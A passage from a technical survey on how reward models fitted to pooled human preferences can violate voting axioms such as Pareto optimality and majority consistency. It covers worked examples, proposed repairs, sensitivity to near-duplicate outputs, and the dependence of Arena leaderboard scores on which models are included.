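This holds only if a leads b and b leads c by the same amount, s. The total for a is 2/3 + 2/3, so σ(s) + σ(2s) = 4/3, which gives s ≈ 0.47. The rewards are therefore 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Since r(a) = 2θ₁ + θ₂ and r(b) = θ₁ + θ₂, the weights are θ₁ = r(a) − r(b) ≈ 0.47 and θ₂ = 2r(b) − r(a) = 0. The same happens for any majority share p, with σ(s) + σ(2s) = 2p. For example, a 3–2 split gives θ ≈ (0.27, 0).

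The zero weight on detail comes from the vote counts. Outputs a and b differ by one unit of frankness, while b and c differ by one unit of frankness and one unit of detail. Both pairs split 2–1, so the extra detail made no difference to the vote. But the raters may still care about detail. The votes would be the same if the first two raters had the weights (1, 4), so that detail mattered four times as much to them as frankness, and the third had the weights (−1, 0).

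Now add a near-copy of each output. The copies a′, b′ and c′ are all slightly less frank, by an amount ε, and c′ is also slightly more detailed, by δε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the raters' weights and a fit to all fifteen pairs give:

| Output | Features | Place for the first two raters | Place for the third rater | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.93 |
| **a′** | (1.9, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |
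| **b** | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.51 |
| **b′** | (0.9, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| **c′** | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5 | 1 | −0.04 |
| **c** | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

All three raters prefer c′ to c. The first two value its extra detail more than the frankness it loses, and the third prefers less frankness. But the fitted weights are about (0.42, 0.09), which put c′ last, and the model predicts that only 49 per cent of raters prefer c′ to c. The fitted ranking also violates PMC, because two of the three raters share a different ranking that a linear reward can produce.

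The data include the unanimous comparison, but it has too little influence on the weights to prevent the reversal. The model would rank c′ above c only if the weight on detail were more than twice the weight on frankness. With such weights, b's lead over c would be more than three times a's lead over b, although the two votes were equally close. The best weights that meet this condition would reduce the average loss per rater by about 0.02 on the pair c′ and c, but raise it by about 0.05 on the other fourteen pairs.

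### How far the theorem reaches

Ge and colleagues prove that the failure also occurs with losses other than the logistic loss. Let ℓ(t) be the penalty for a comparison in which the rejected output's reward exceeds the preferred one's by t. Linear reward fitting violates both PO and PMC if ℓ(t) < ℓ(0) for some t and ℓ is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. The logistic, exponential and hinge losses all meet these conditions. The condition on ℓ(0) excludes losses such as max(0, t), which are already at their minimum at t = 0. For those losses, θ = 0 is an optimum even though it gives every output the same reward.

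A missing comparison caused the PO violation in the previous section. Missing comparisons cannot explain the violation here, because the theorem assumes complete rankings and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair.

The proof follows the worked example. For any qualifying loss, Ge and colleagues find a majority share p for which every optimum on a, b and c gives frankness a weight above some positive number K and detail a weight below some number M. They then choose δ small enough that δM is less than K. If ε were zero, each copy would coincide with its original, so the loss would count every comparison among a, b and c four times and add a constant for the three comparisons between an original and its copy. The optimal weights would therefore be the same as before. When ε rises slightly above zero, the optimum can move only slightly, so for small enough ε the reward of c′, which is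 ε(−θ₁ + δθ₂), is negative.

The published proof wrongly gives the weights (1, 1) as an example that produces the majority's ranking. These weights give c′ a reward of −(1 − δ)ε, which is lower than c's reward. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof has an incorrect value of θ and that the theorem holds once this is corrected. For example, the weights (1, 2/δ) produce the majority's ranking whenever ε is less than 1.

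### A budget for the weights

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a more intuitive explanation. Suppose two outputs differ by the feature vector v, and raters disagree about which is better. The loss then contains both log(1 + exp(−θ · v)) and log(1 + exp(θ · v)). One of these terms is large whenever θ · v is far from zero, so large weights in the direction of v raise the loss. If the disputed pairs differ in enough directions to span the feature space, the loss in effect limits the overall size of θ, and the paper compares this limit to a finite budget. Comparisons in common directions, or between outputs that lie far apart, can add more to the loss when the model ranks them wrongly, so they have more influence on how training uses the budget.

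In the worked example, c′ and c are 0.11 apart, while the twelve disputed comparisons between different groups of twins span distances from 0.9 to 2.3. Changing either the frequency or the distance can undo the reversal. If the developer collected the comparison of c′ with c five times as often as each of the others, the fit would put c′ above c. With equal counts, the fit would also put c′ above c if ε were 0.5 instead of 0.1.

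An explicit cap on the length of θ can produce a reversal even with only one rater. Hollender and Kraiczy's example has three outputs, u = (1, 0), v = (0, 0) and w = (−δ, δ). The rater's weights are (ε, 1), with ε between 0 and 1, and θ must have length 1. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the rater scores u at 0.5, w at 0.05 and v at 0, so u ≻ w ≻ v. Two of the three comparisons involve u, and both depend almost entirely on the first feature. The θ with the lowest loss is therefore about (1.00, 0.06), which gives w a reward of −0.09 and ranks it below v. A θ of length 1 in the same direction as the rater's weights would rank all three outputs correctly, but its loss would be 1.68 instead of 1.34.

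This second failure could not occur without the cap. Scaling up the rater's own weights would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, whereas any θ that gets a comparison wrong has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Developers often penalise large weights to prevent overfitting, and a strong enough penalty acts like the cap, so it can make a reward model contradict a perfectly consistent rater with whom nobody disagrees.

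Hollender and Kraiczy also show that the original failure can occur with only four outputs. Three outputs that do not lie on a line are always safe under the Bradley–Terry loss with complete comparisons, provided a finite best fit exists, because the linear model can match any rewards for them. Adding a duplicate of one of the three can cause a violation.

### Do more flexible reward models help?

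Hollender and Kraiczy test whether these reversals happen because linear rewards are too simple. They keep the raters linear but make the reward model more flexible. Their theorems cover losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. The logistic loss meets these conditions.

For any fixed d, both PO and PMC can fail when rewards are polynomials of degree at most d. The counterexample uses two features, three raters and d(d + 1) + 2 outputs, which is 8 outputs for quadratic rewards and 112 for polynomials of degree ten.

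In the construction, two raters judge outputs only by the first feature, x, and the third judges only by the second, y. Nearly all the outputs trade one feature against the other, so the raters disagree about every pair except one. The exception is an output at (0, 0) and a near-copy at (δ, δ), which is better on both features. Hollender and Kraiczy position the remaining outputs so that, if the near-copy coincided with its original, an unrestricted fit would give each output the reward −x − y. They include enough outputs that no other polynomial of degree d could match these rewards. For small δ, the best polynomial stays close to −x − y, and the near-copy gets a lower reward than its original although every rater prefers it.

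A reward that falls as either feature rises can still be the best fit to raters who like both features. In this data, whenever x rises among the disputed outputs, y falls by more, so −(x + y) rises with x and is higher for the outputs the majority prefers. In only one compared pair is one output better on both features, and the two outputs are too close for it to affect the fit much.

The other theorem concerns small neural networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the features and replaces negative results with zero (a "ReLU"), and the reward is a weighted sum of the units' results plus a constant. For every number of units d ≥ 2, there is a finite bound W such that PO can fail for networks whose parameters all lie between −W and W. The number of outputs required grows in proportion to d³. This theorem covers PO but not PMC. Such a network's reward consists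 of flat pieces joined at creases, and the proof places enough outputs on the pieces to determine the slope of every optimal network near the critical pair.

Both theorems fix the reward model first and then choose outputs on which it fails. If the outputs are fixed first, the result changes. Polynomials of degree m − 1 can assign any rewards to any m outputs with different feature vectors, so the fit matches the unrestricted one and satisfies PO on those outputs. Extra flexibility therefore helps with a given dataset. It helps less with outputs that the language model will produce later, because raters have not compared them and the reward model has to generalise.

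### When the raters are written principles

Hollender and Kraiczy had in mind methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where each written principle can be treated as a rater that prefers whichever response follows it better. PO then requires that a response which is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another gets a higher reward. They argue that the axiom matters more here than with a large crowd, because a handful of principles will often all agree, while a thousand people rarely do. They also find the linear assumption more plausible for principles, based on the *linear representation hypothesis* that some high-level concepts correspond approximately to directions in a network's internal features.

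A reversal is also harder to excuse when the outputs are judged against written principles rather than by people. People who agree may share a mistake or have incompatible reasons, which might justify overriding them. But if a developer writes two principles and the model gives a lower reward to the output that does better on both, the model isn't following the principles.

The failure also depends on how the developer combines the principles. If each principle gives every output a numerical score, adding the scores preserves unanimity, as averaging did in the Moral Machine system. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that a weighted sum of linear utilities is linear, so a linear reward model can represent it. PO can fail when the developer reduces the scores to verdicts on pairs, pools the verdicts and fits one model to them. Estimating each principle's weights separately is safer, though the one-rater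 example shows that even a separate fit can fail if something limits the size of the weights.

### From worst cases to large networks

None of these theorems covers the reward models that developers train today. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their results extend to deeper networks and to transformers of a fixed size. Their analysis, like that of Ge and colleagues, concerns the exact minimum of the loss on fixed features. Training usually adjusts the whole network, so the features can change, and it usually stops short of the exact minimum. The proofs also place the outputs at positions chosen to produce a reversal. They show that such an arrangement exists for every fixed degree or width, but not how often real outputs come close to one.

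The reversals are arguably also harmless, because they involve near-copies. In the worked example, the reward of c exceeds that of c′ by only 0.04. Policy training would raise the odds of c over c′ by 4 per cent if β is 1 and by 46 per cent if β is 10. Neither increase seems alarming for two outputs that are almost the same.

This reassurance is limited, because a linear reward makes the same error over longer distances. Suppose the language model produces an output at (−2, 1), which differs from c in the same direction as c′ but twenty times as far. If the raters still judge by the weights given above, all three clearly prefer it to c. The fitted reward is −0.76, so the reward model predicts that only 32 per cent would. Two outputs can also be close in the reward model's features but differ in something people care about a great deal, such as whether a medical dose is correct.

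Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a linear Bradley–Terry fit reverses people's preferences in a dataset of real rankings. For each question for public deliberation, a group of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. The researchers sampled 500 questions and described each statement by 768 features from a frozen language model. The fitted reward reversed 2.2 per cent of the unanimous preferences and 22.7 per cent of the majority preferences that were not unanimous. An unrestricted fit to the complete rankings would have reversed no unanimous preference. The linear fit could not match this because the sample involved 1,500 independent differences in reward and the model had only 768 weights. However, a different way of choosing the weights, which the next section discusses, reversed only 0.4 per cent, so the features do not explain most of the reversals.

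Some of these reversals may not be errors. Five people with no real preference between two statements who ranked them at random would all agree about one time in 16. A model that learns from many questions may be right to overrule such an accidental agreement, but no one can tell from the rankings alone which agreements were accidental.

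## Can the dominance axioms be enforced, and at what cost?

In the previous section's worked example, the fit ranked c above c′ even though all three raters preferred c′ and the weights (1, 4) would have satisfied both PO and PMC. Researchers have proposed four repairs. Two choose the weights by a different rule, one allows a nonlinear reward, and one changes the comparisons.

### A loss that counts only majorities

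Ge and colleagues first try fitting a linear reward to the majority's verdict on each pair. With unrestricted rewards, this kind of fit gave the Copeland ranking. With linear rewards, it satisfies PMC for any nondecreasing loss ℓ that can fall below ℓ(0). If some weights produce the majority's ranking, multiplying them by a large number drives every penalty towards its minimum, which is zero for the logistic loss. Weights that produce any other ranking get at least one majority verdict wrong, and the penalty on that pair is at least ℓ(0), or about 0.69 for the logistic loss. In the worked example, this fit therefore ranks c′ above c.

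PO can still fail on other profiles. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only majority verdicts violates it. Their example has nine outputs and four features. For each feature, one output scores +1 and another scores −1, and both score zero on the other three features. The ninth output is a compromise that scores 1/5 on all four features, and it beats every other output by majority. But no linear reward can rank it first, because its reward is at most four-fifths of the largest absolute weight, and one of the other outputs always has a reward equal to that weight.

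A linear rule must therefore rank some output above the compromise, but the majority verdicts aren't enough to determine which output it can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. Each of the five raters ranks one of the four positive outputs first and the compromise second. If the first places go to outputs 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, no rater ranks output 1 first, so everyone prefers the compromise to it. If they go to 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4, everyone prefers the compromise to output 2. Ge and colleagues construct a set of rankings like this for every output the rule might choose, and arrange the lower places so that the majority verdicts are identical across the sets. A rule that uses only those verdicts returns the same ranking for every set, so it reverses a unanimous preference in at least one of them.

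### Filling the ranking one position at a time

A rule that satisfies PO must therefore distinguish a 5–0 vote from a 3–2 vote. Ge and colleagues propose one that they call *Leximax Copeland subject to PO*:

1. Give each output its Copeland score.
2. Take the output with the highest score, and check whether any weights rank it first while respecting every unanimous preference. If none do, try the output with the next-highest score, and so on.
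3. Fix the first position and fill the second in the same way, then the third, until the ranking is complete.

Each check is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Whenever a has to rank above b, the program requires θ · (xₐ − x_b) ≥ 1. (The 1 excludes nothing, because multiplying θ by a large number turns any positive lead into a lead of at least 1.)

Suppose outputs E, F and G each score 1 on a different one of three features and 0 on the others, while H scores 1/3 on all three. Three raters weight the features (1, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 1), so their rankings are E ≻ H ≻ F ≻ G, F ≻ H ≻ E ≻ G and G ≻ H ≻ E ≻ F, respectively. The Copeland scores are 3 for H, 2 for E, 1 for F and 0 for G. H can't rank first, because its reward is always the average of the other three outputs' rewards. E can, so the final ranking is E ≻ H ≻ F ≻ G,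 which overrules only one majority, the 2–1 preference for H over E.

Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies four axioms. PO holds because every check includes it. PMC holds because, if a linear reward can produce the majority's ranking, each output passes its check in Copeland order. Majority consistency holds because an output that most raters rank first has the highest Copeland score, and the ranking of any one of those raters shows that it can come first. The last axiom, *winner monotonicity*, requires that the top output stay on top if a rater moves it up. The rule fails Condorcet consistency, as H shows, but no linear rule could satisfy it there.

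The rule needs a lot of information, because the developer must know the majority's verdict on every pair and whether it was unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from a sample. That works for clear majorities but not for unanimity. If 2 per cent of people disagree, a sample of twenty will still be unanimous about two-thirds of the time.

The raters' rankings must also be linear. Otherwise there may be no weights that respect every unanimous preference, in which case the rule returns nothing. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption without collecting complete rankings. The number of linear programs grows with the square of the number of outputs, to as many as two million for 2,000 outputs. The rule also fails even a weak form of separability, because two groups of raters that produce the same ranking separately can produce a different one when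 combined.

### Why minimising disagreement is not enough

The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. When all rankings are available, it satisfies both PO and PMC. Ge and colleagues show that when the rule can choose only among linear rankings, it still satisfies PMC and separability but no longer satisfies PO or majority consistency.

Their example has six raters, seven features and twenty outputs in seven groups. The order within each group depends on whether one feature's weight θ exceeds another's. All six raters agree on the first group, and each dissents on a different one of the other six groups. The majority's preferences would require θ₁ > θ₂, θ₂ > θ₃ and so on up to θ₇ > θ₁, which is impossible, so the rule has to reverse the majority's order in at least one group.

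The first group contains only two outputs, so reversing it contradicts six comparisons. Every other group contains three outputs, and so three pairs. Reversing one of these groups raises the number of contradicted comparisons from three to fifteen, an increase of twelve. The rule therefore reverses the first group, even though all six raters rank the losing output above the other nineteen. Ge and colleagues find that adding explicit PO constraints solves this but loses separability.

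### Adding slack to the reward

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that the raters' rankings are linear. They give each compared output c its own adjustment, or *slack*:

r(c) = θ · x_c + ε_c.

A linear program then minimises the total slack, Σ|ε_c|, subject to

θ · (xₐ − x_b) + εₐ − ε_b ≥ η

for every pair on which the reward must put a above b. The margin η is a small positive number. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise scaling up θ could make the slack look negligible.

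The required pairs include every unanimous preference and every majority preference that the procedure for breaking cycles keeps. If there is a cycle, the method orders the outputs by their number of majority defeats, fewest first, and drops every majority preference that contradicts this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because if every rater prefers a to b, then b loses to a and to every output that beats a, so b has more defeats. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it keeps all its wins. The reward with slack therefore satisfies PO, PMC, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency on every profile.

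But this treatment of cycles is crude. In the cycle from Mishra's paper, each output loses to one other, so the method has to break a three-way tie. Depending on how it does so, it may discard the 75–25 majority and keep the 55–45 one.

For E, F, G and H, the minimum total slack is 2η. The linear part gives E, F and G rewards of 2η, η and 0, and gives H their average, η. Adding slack of 2η to H raises its reward to 3η, so H ranks first.

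If the slack is zero, a linear reward can satisfy all the requirements. Positive slack doesn't prove that none can, since the chosen margin may be too large. To prove impossibility, Nasipuri and colleagues look for positive multiples of the required feature differences that add up to zero. Here (x_H − x_E) + (x_H − x_F) + (x_H − x_G) = 0, so under any weights the differences between H's reward and those of E, F and G add up to zero and cannot all be positive.

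With m outputs, the smallest total slack is at most η · ⌊m²/4⌋, because we can set every weight to zero and use slack alone to space the outputs η apart. Four outputs then need slacks of 1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η and −1.5η, whose sizes add up to 4η. In the worst cases, the method needs at least half the bound, because the outputs' features are so similar that no allowed weights can separate any two by more than η/2. The total stays bounded as m grows if η shrinks like 1/m², as Nasipuri and colleagues stress, but this mostly reflects the choice of units, and a reward that ignores the features achieves the same bound.

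### Which part of the reward can score new outputs?

Only outputs that raters have compared have slack. A new output has features but no slack, so its score comes from θ alone, and the guarantees don't cover that score. In the example, θ alone ranks E first and ties H with F.

Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second term to the objective, λ · Σuₐ_b, where uₐ_b is the amount by which θ alone falls short of the margin on a required pair. Suppose one rater ranks four outputs c₃ ≻ c₂ ≻ c₄ ≻ c₁, and a single feature has the values −3, −2, −1 and 60 for c₁ to c₄. With η = 1, the smallest total slack is 3.03, but the weight that achieves it is negative and reverses four of the six pairwise preferences. Setting λ to 30 makes the weight positive, which reverses only two preferences but raises the total slack to 4.95.

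A larger λ generally produces fewer reversals and more slack, up to a limit that depends on the distances between outputs. Counting reversals exactly would require an integer program, which is much harder to solve. The linear version instead penalises the size of each shortfall, so reversals don't always fall as λ rises. Nasipuri and colleagues saw small exceptions of this kind in a simulation with 3 raters, 25 outputs and 10 features.

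### How well did the slack method work?

In the main simulation, 11 raters ranked 50 outputs with 25 random features. Their rankings varied around a linear reference ranking. The researchers tested eleven levels of disagreement over 20 runs and compared θ from each slack program with a linear Bradley–Terry fit. The slack program with the λ term consistently reversed the fewest preferences, and its advantage over Bradley–Terry grew as the raters disagreed more. In a smaller simulation with 3 raters, 6 outputs and 5 features, neither slack program reversed any preferences, which is expected when there are almost as many features as outputs.

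The real data were the deliberation rankings on 500 questions described in the previous section. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed 17.51 per cent of the required preferences, and θ from the slack method reversed 1.39 per cent. Nasipuri and colleagues report this as a 16.12 per cent reduction, but it is a reduction of 16.12 percentage points. Reversals fell by 92 per cent, from about 525 of roughly 3,000 pairs to about 40. The slack method was also faster, taking 12 minutes instead of 50.

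The comparison favours the slack method in several ways. The researchers counted reversals on the same pairs they had used to choose the weights, so the result doesn't show how θ would perform on new statements. The slack method also targets reversals directly, while Bradley–Terry tries to match the share of raters on each side. And the Bradley–Terry optimiser ran for at most 100 iterations and kept every weight between −1 and 1, which may have prevented it from reaching its best fit.

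The researchers repeated the test after compressing the 768 features into fewer:

| Features | All reversals, slack method | All reversals, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous reversals, slack method | Unanimous reversals, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **768** | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| **500** | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| **250** | 20.6% | 23.9% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| **150** | 23.5% | 25.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% |

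With 150 features, the overall advantage is only about 2 percentage points. This suggests that much of the original result came from having enough weights to fit these particular questions closely, though only a test on new questions could confirm it.

Bradley–Terry also reverses fewer unanimous preferences than the slack method in all three compressed versions. This is probably because the slack method penalises a shortfall on a 5–0 pair no more than the same shortfall on a 3–2 pair, whereas in the Bradley–Terry loss the two dissenting votes on a 3–2 pair partly cancel the other three. So the current slack method is not clearly better for a developer who mainly cares about PO. Giving unanimous pairs a larger penalty would be an obvious change to try.

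### Adding features instead of slack

Slack is equivalent to giving each output a private feature that is 1 for that output and 0 for all others. A developer could instead add features that new outputs share. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* argues that this also has a drawback. It divides a reward model's excess loss (its loss beyond that of a perfect prediction of the raters' choices) into *embedding loss*, which comes from features that fail to distinguish outputs, and *agreement cost*, which comes from preferences that no single reward can match.

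For example, suppose three outputs have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two-thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, two-thirds the second to the third, and two-thirds the third to the first. A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first output from the third, so it must predict an even split between them. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three, but it still can't match the votes because they form a cycle. The smallest excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison for both models, but it is all embedding loss for the first model and all agreement cost for the second.

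In experiments on three real preference datasets (Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench), the total excess loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. A model can always ignore extra features, so adding them can't raise the lowest achievable loss. The higher loss with more features must therefore have another cause, such as limited data or imperfect fitting. Richer features also only partly help with the axioms. They bring the linear fit closer to the unrestricted one, which satisfies PO when raters have compared all pairs equally often but still violates PMC.

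### Choosing the comparisons

The majority loss, Leximax Copeland and the slack method all concern outputs that raters have compared. In the worked example, the weights (1, 3) and (1, 4) both give the ranking that Leximax Copeland selects. Suppose the language model produces a new output at (−1, 0.3). All three raters would prefer it to c, which is at (0, 0), but the weights (1, 3) give it a reward of −0.1 and rank it below c.

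Hollender and Kraiczy therefore extend PO to all possible outputs. A linear rater with weights v prefers b to a whenever v · (b − a) is positive, so the preference depends only on the direction from a to b. The extended axiom requires the reward to increase in every direction that all raters prefer. If any such direction exists, θ must be a weighted sum of the raters' weight vectors, with no negative coefficients.

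Ordinary loss-based training provably satisfies this axiom under ideal conditions. The comparisons must cover all directions uniformly and have equal lengths, and at least two raters must have different directions. The theorem covers the logistic loss and many others. Because the data are symmetrical, each rater's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that rater's weights, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose θ fails to increase in some direction that all raters prefer. Turning θ towards that direction, without changing its length, can then reduce its angle to every rater's weights. That lowers every rater's loss, so θ was not optimal.

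For the logistic loss, the best θ points exactly along the sum of the raters' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. This is because the penalty log(1 + exp(−t)) equals log(2 cosh(t/2)) − t/2. The first term is the same whichever output the rater prefers, and the second, averaged over all directions, is proportional to −θ · v/‖v‖. For the three raters in the worked example, the sum is about (−0.51, 1.94). A θ in this direction ranks c′ above c, as all three prefer, but ranks b above a, although two of the three prefer a.

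PMC therefore fails even with ideal data. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that PMC is desirable in this setting. If each rater has one of two sets of weights, PMC requires the reward to switch from one set to the other as soon as the majority changes. They suggest that a gradual transition, which summing the weight vectors provides, would suit many applications better.

Both conditions on the data matter. With the Bradley–Terry loss, PO can fail if lengths vary with direction, even when the directions are uniform. Developers can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. In the worked example, this step alone changes the fitted weights to about (0.27, 1.15), which produce the majority's ranking and satisfy PO on the six outputs.

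Uniform directions are much harder to achieve. Real outputs are unlikely to differ equally in all of several hundred directions, and Hollender and Kraiczy have not yet worked out how many comparisons would be enough. They suggest checking which directions dominate the data, then reweighting comparisons or collecting more. Uniformity also depends on the scale of each feature, so stretching the frankness axis, for instance, would change the balance between the raters.

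A developer who knows which rater made each comparison can also get a weighted sum of the required kind by fitting each rater's weights separately and averaging them, as in the Moral Machine system. The data need not be uniform, but each rater must make enough comparisons for the developer to estimate their weights accurately.

### Comparing the four repairs

| | Axioms satisfied | Assumptions | Computation | Use on new outputs |
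|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority loss** | PMC, but not PO | A majority verdict on every pair | Ordinary training | θ scores them, with no guarantee |
| **Leximax Copeland subject to PO** | PO, PMC, majority consistency, winner monotonicity | Majority and unanimity information on every pair; linear raters | Up to about m²/2 linear programs | θ scores them, with no guarantee |
| **Slack method** | PO, PMC, Condorcet and majority consistency, but only with the slack included | Majority and unanimity information on the compared pairs | One linear program | θ scores them without the slack, with no guarantee |
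| **Controlled comparisons** | PO, but not PMC | Linear raters; uniform directions; equal lengths | Ordinary training on special data | θ scores them, and PO still holds |

When the judgements come from a handful of written principles, controlled comparisons or separate fits seem the better choice, because they extend PO to new outputs. PO seldom applies to a large crowd's judgements, and a developer who wants to follow majorities can use the majority loss, which takes far less computation than Leximax Copeland. All four repairs assume honest answers. Under Leximax Copeland, a single rater can remove a PO constraint by misreporting one preference. A later section examines this kind of problem.

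## How much do near-duplicate outputs change the result?

The near-copies in the previous two sections mattered because a fit could rank them in the wrong order. Adding a near-copy can also change the order of the other outputs, even when rewards are unrestricted.

In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed an axiom for this problem called **independence of clones**. Outputs are *clones* if no rater ranks any other output between them. Removing one clone, while leaving at least one other, must not change whether any given non-clone wins or whether one of the clones wins.

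Suppose C in the five-rater example is a clumsy paraphrase of B instead of a vague answer. The rankings stay the same (A ≻ B ≻ C for three raters, B ≻ C ≻ A for two). All five raters place B and C next to each other, so the two are clones. A still beats B when they are the only outputs, but adding C puts B first under both Borda and the Bradley–Terry fit. Both methods therefore violate the axiom.

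Independence of clones is much weaker than IIA, because it lets other outputs affect the result as long as they aren't clones of an output already in the set. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out. Instant runoff and Split Cycle both satisfy it, and both choose A here with or without the paraphrase.

The main argument against independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), that comparisons with other outputs show how strongly people prefer one output to another, also fails for clones. If C is just a paraphrase of B, ranking A below both gives the same information twice.

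### Borda and Copeland on clones

The reversal in the example depends on all five raters preferring B to its paraphrase. If they had split evenly between the two wordings, B's total share of wins would be 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and A would stay ahead with 1.2. B overtakes A only if more than 80 per cent of raters prefer the original wording. So under Borda, the clone that helps an output most is one that raters can tell is slightly worse.

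With only two distinct answers, copies that raters cannot tell apart never change the Borda order. With three they can, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show with a population of three types. In their example, 64 per cent of choices favour a over b, 64 per cent favour b over c, and 55 per cent favour c over a. They then add an exact copy of c. Counting each output as tied with itself, the average win rates are:

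| | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 53% | 51% |
| **b** | 50% | 53% |
| **c** | 47% | 48% |

The copy usually loses to b and usually beats a, so adding it moves b into first place, even though nobody's opinion of a or b has changed.

Copeland does better when there is a Condorcet winner. In the five-rater example, A beats B and every paraphrase of B, so A stays first however many paraphrases the developer adds. If the developer copies the Condorcet winner instead, the original and its copies each beat every output outside that group, so one of the group wins.

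In a cycle, however, Copeland can be more sensitive than Borda. The three outputs in Procaccia and colleagues' example tie under Copeland, and the copy of c gives b a second win and first place. In the cycle from Mishra's paper, Borda ranks B first, and it takes two extra copies of A to put C ahead. Copeland starts from a three-way tie, and one extra copy of A is enough. (Maximal lotteries, which a later section examines, are immune to exact copies even in cycles.)

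### Why language models produce so many clones

The outputs that raters compare tend to include several versions of the same answer, whereas candidates in an election are usually different people. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's probability often concentrates around a few meanings and styles, so one answer appears with different wording, order or length. How many versions the raters see depends partly on how the developer samples and filters outputs, which has nothing to do with what people prefer.

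A developer can merge exact copies before training, but merging near-copies is harder because someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as one.

### Weighting outputs by how unusual they are

Procaccia and colleagues replace Tideman's definition with one based on distance. They represent each output by a list of numbers, such as an embedding from a language model, and treat two outputs as approximate clones if their lists are close. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an output within ε of an existing one has two results:

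- the new output and the existing one get rewards within δ of each other;
- no earlier output's reward changes by more than δ.

Tideman's axiom protects only the winner, while this one protects all the rewards. It applies only when the data match the population's true shares on every pair, because otherwise extra comparisons can carry real information.

The table above shows that the standard fit fails. An exact copy is at distance zero from the original, so no choice of ε could prevent the change in the rewards.

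Their repair gives each output a weight w, equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other sampled output. The new loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both outputs:

L(r) = −Σ w(x) · w(y) · p(x, y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(x) · r(x)².

For example, suppose the space is a unit square with outputs at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third output at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The original and its copy share the remaining 0.42, so together they count for little more than the 0.375 that the original had alone.

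The weighted fit ranks outputs by a weighted average win rate, in which beating an output from a crowded region counts for less. When the outputs are evenly spread, it gives the same rewards as the standard fit. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, provided each rater's reward changes only gradually with the distance between outputs.

That condition excludes the five-rater example. If raters' rewards change gradually and their choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, they must split almost evenly between near-identical outputs, whereas all five raters prefer B to its paraphrase. If A has a weight of ½ and the two wordings have ¼ each, B's weighted win rate is 57.5 per cent and A's is 55 per cent, so B still ranks first. The weights only raise the share of raters who must prefer the original wording for B to rank first, from 80 to 90 per cent.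 Such one-sided preferences could matter in practice, because a paraphrase with an obvious typo may lie very close to the original and still lose nearly every comparison with it.

### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested both fits on a single request, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated the raters. Forty per cent of the raters ranked romance first, then art, then food. Thirty per cent ranked food first, then romance, then art, and the other thirty per cent ranked art first, then food, then romance. They collected 1,000 comparisons, then another 1,000 in which some descriptions focused on restaurants, a near-duplicate of food. They trained small neural networks on each dataset and averaged the results over 20 runs.

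With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second. With the weighted loss, the averages for the three topics stayed roughly the same.

The first result arises because the raters' preferences form a cycle. By their instructions, 70 per cent prefer romance to art, 70 per cent art to food, and 60 per cent food to romance. Extra descriptions of food therefore help art and hurt romance, just as the copy of c helped b. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works with real text and a neural network when the population has such a cycle. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice, and ordinary answers to such a request would probably mix the topics.

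The method also depends on a reliable measure of similarity. Halpern and colleagues observe that instead of finding duplicates, the developer must specify which responses are close. If the embedding puts a correct and an incorrect answer close together, the method will count them as one. The developer must also decide which possible responses the space includes, because an unusual output with no neighbours gets a large weight. In the Paris experiment, a second definition of the space gave similar results.

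### Clones on public leaderboards

The same problem affects rankings of whole AI models. On the best-known public leaderboard, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a user types a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for one. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and rescales the results to look like Elo ratings, the scores used in chess. The alternatives here are the AI models, and each one's score depends on which rivals it faced.

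Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured this dependence on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They removed one family of models at a time, such as all versions of Claude, and refitted the scores. This moved some of the remaining models by one to four places relative to one another. Leaving out votes adds noise, so they also compared the effect of removing a single model with that of removing the same number of votes at random. For 38 per cent of models, including or excluding one other model made a bigger difference than the random removals did.

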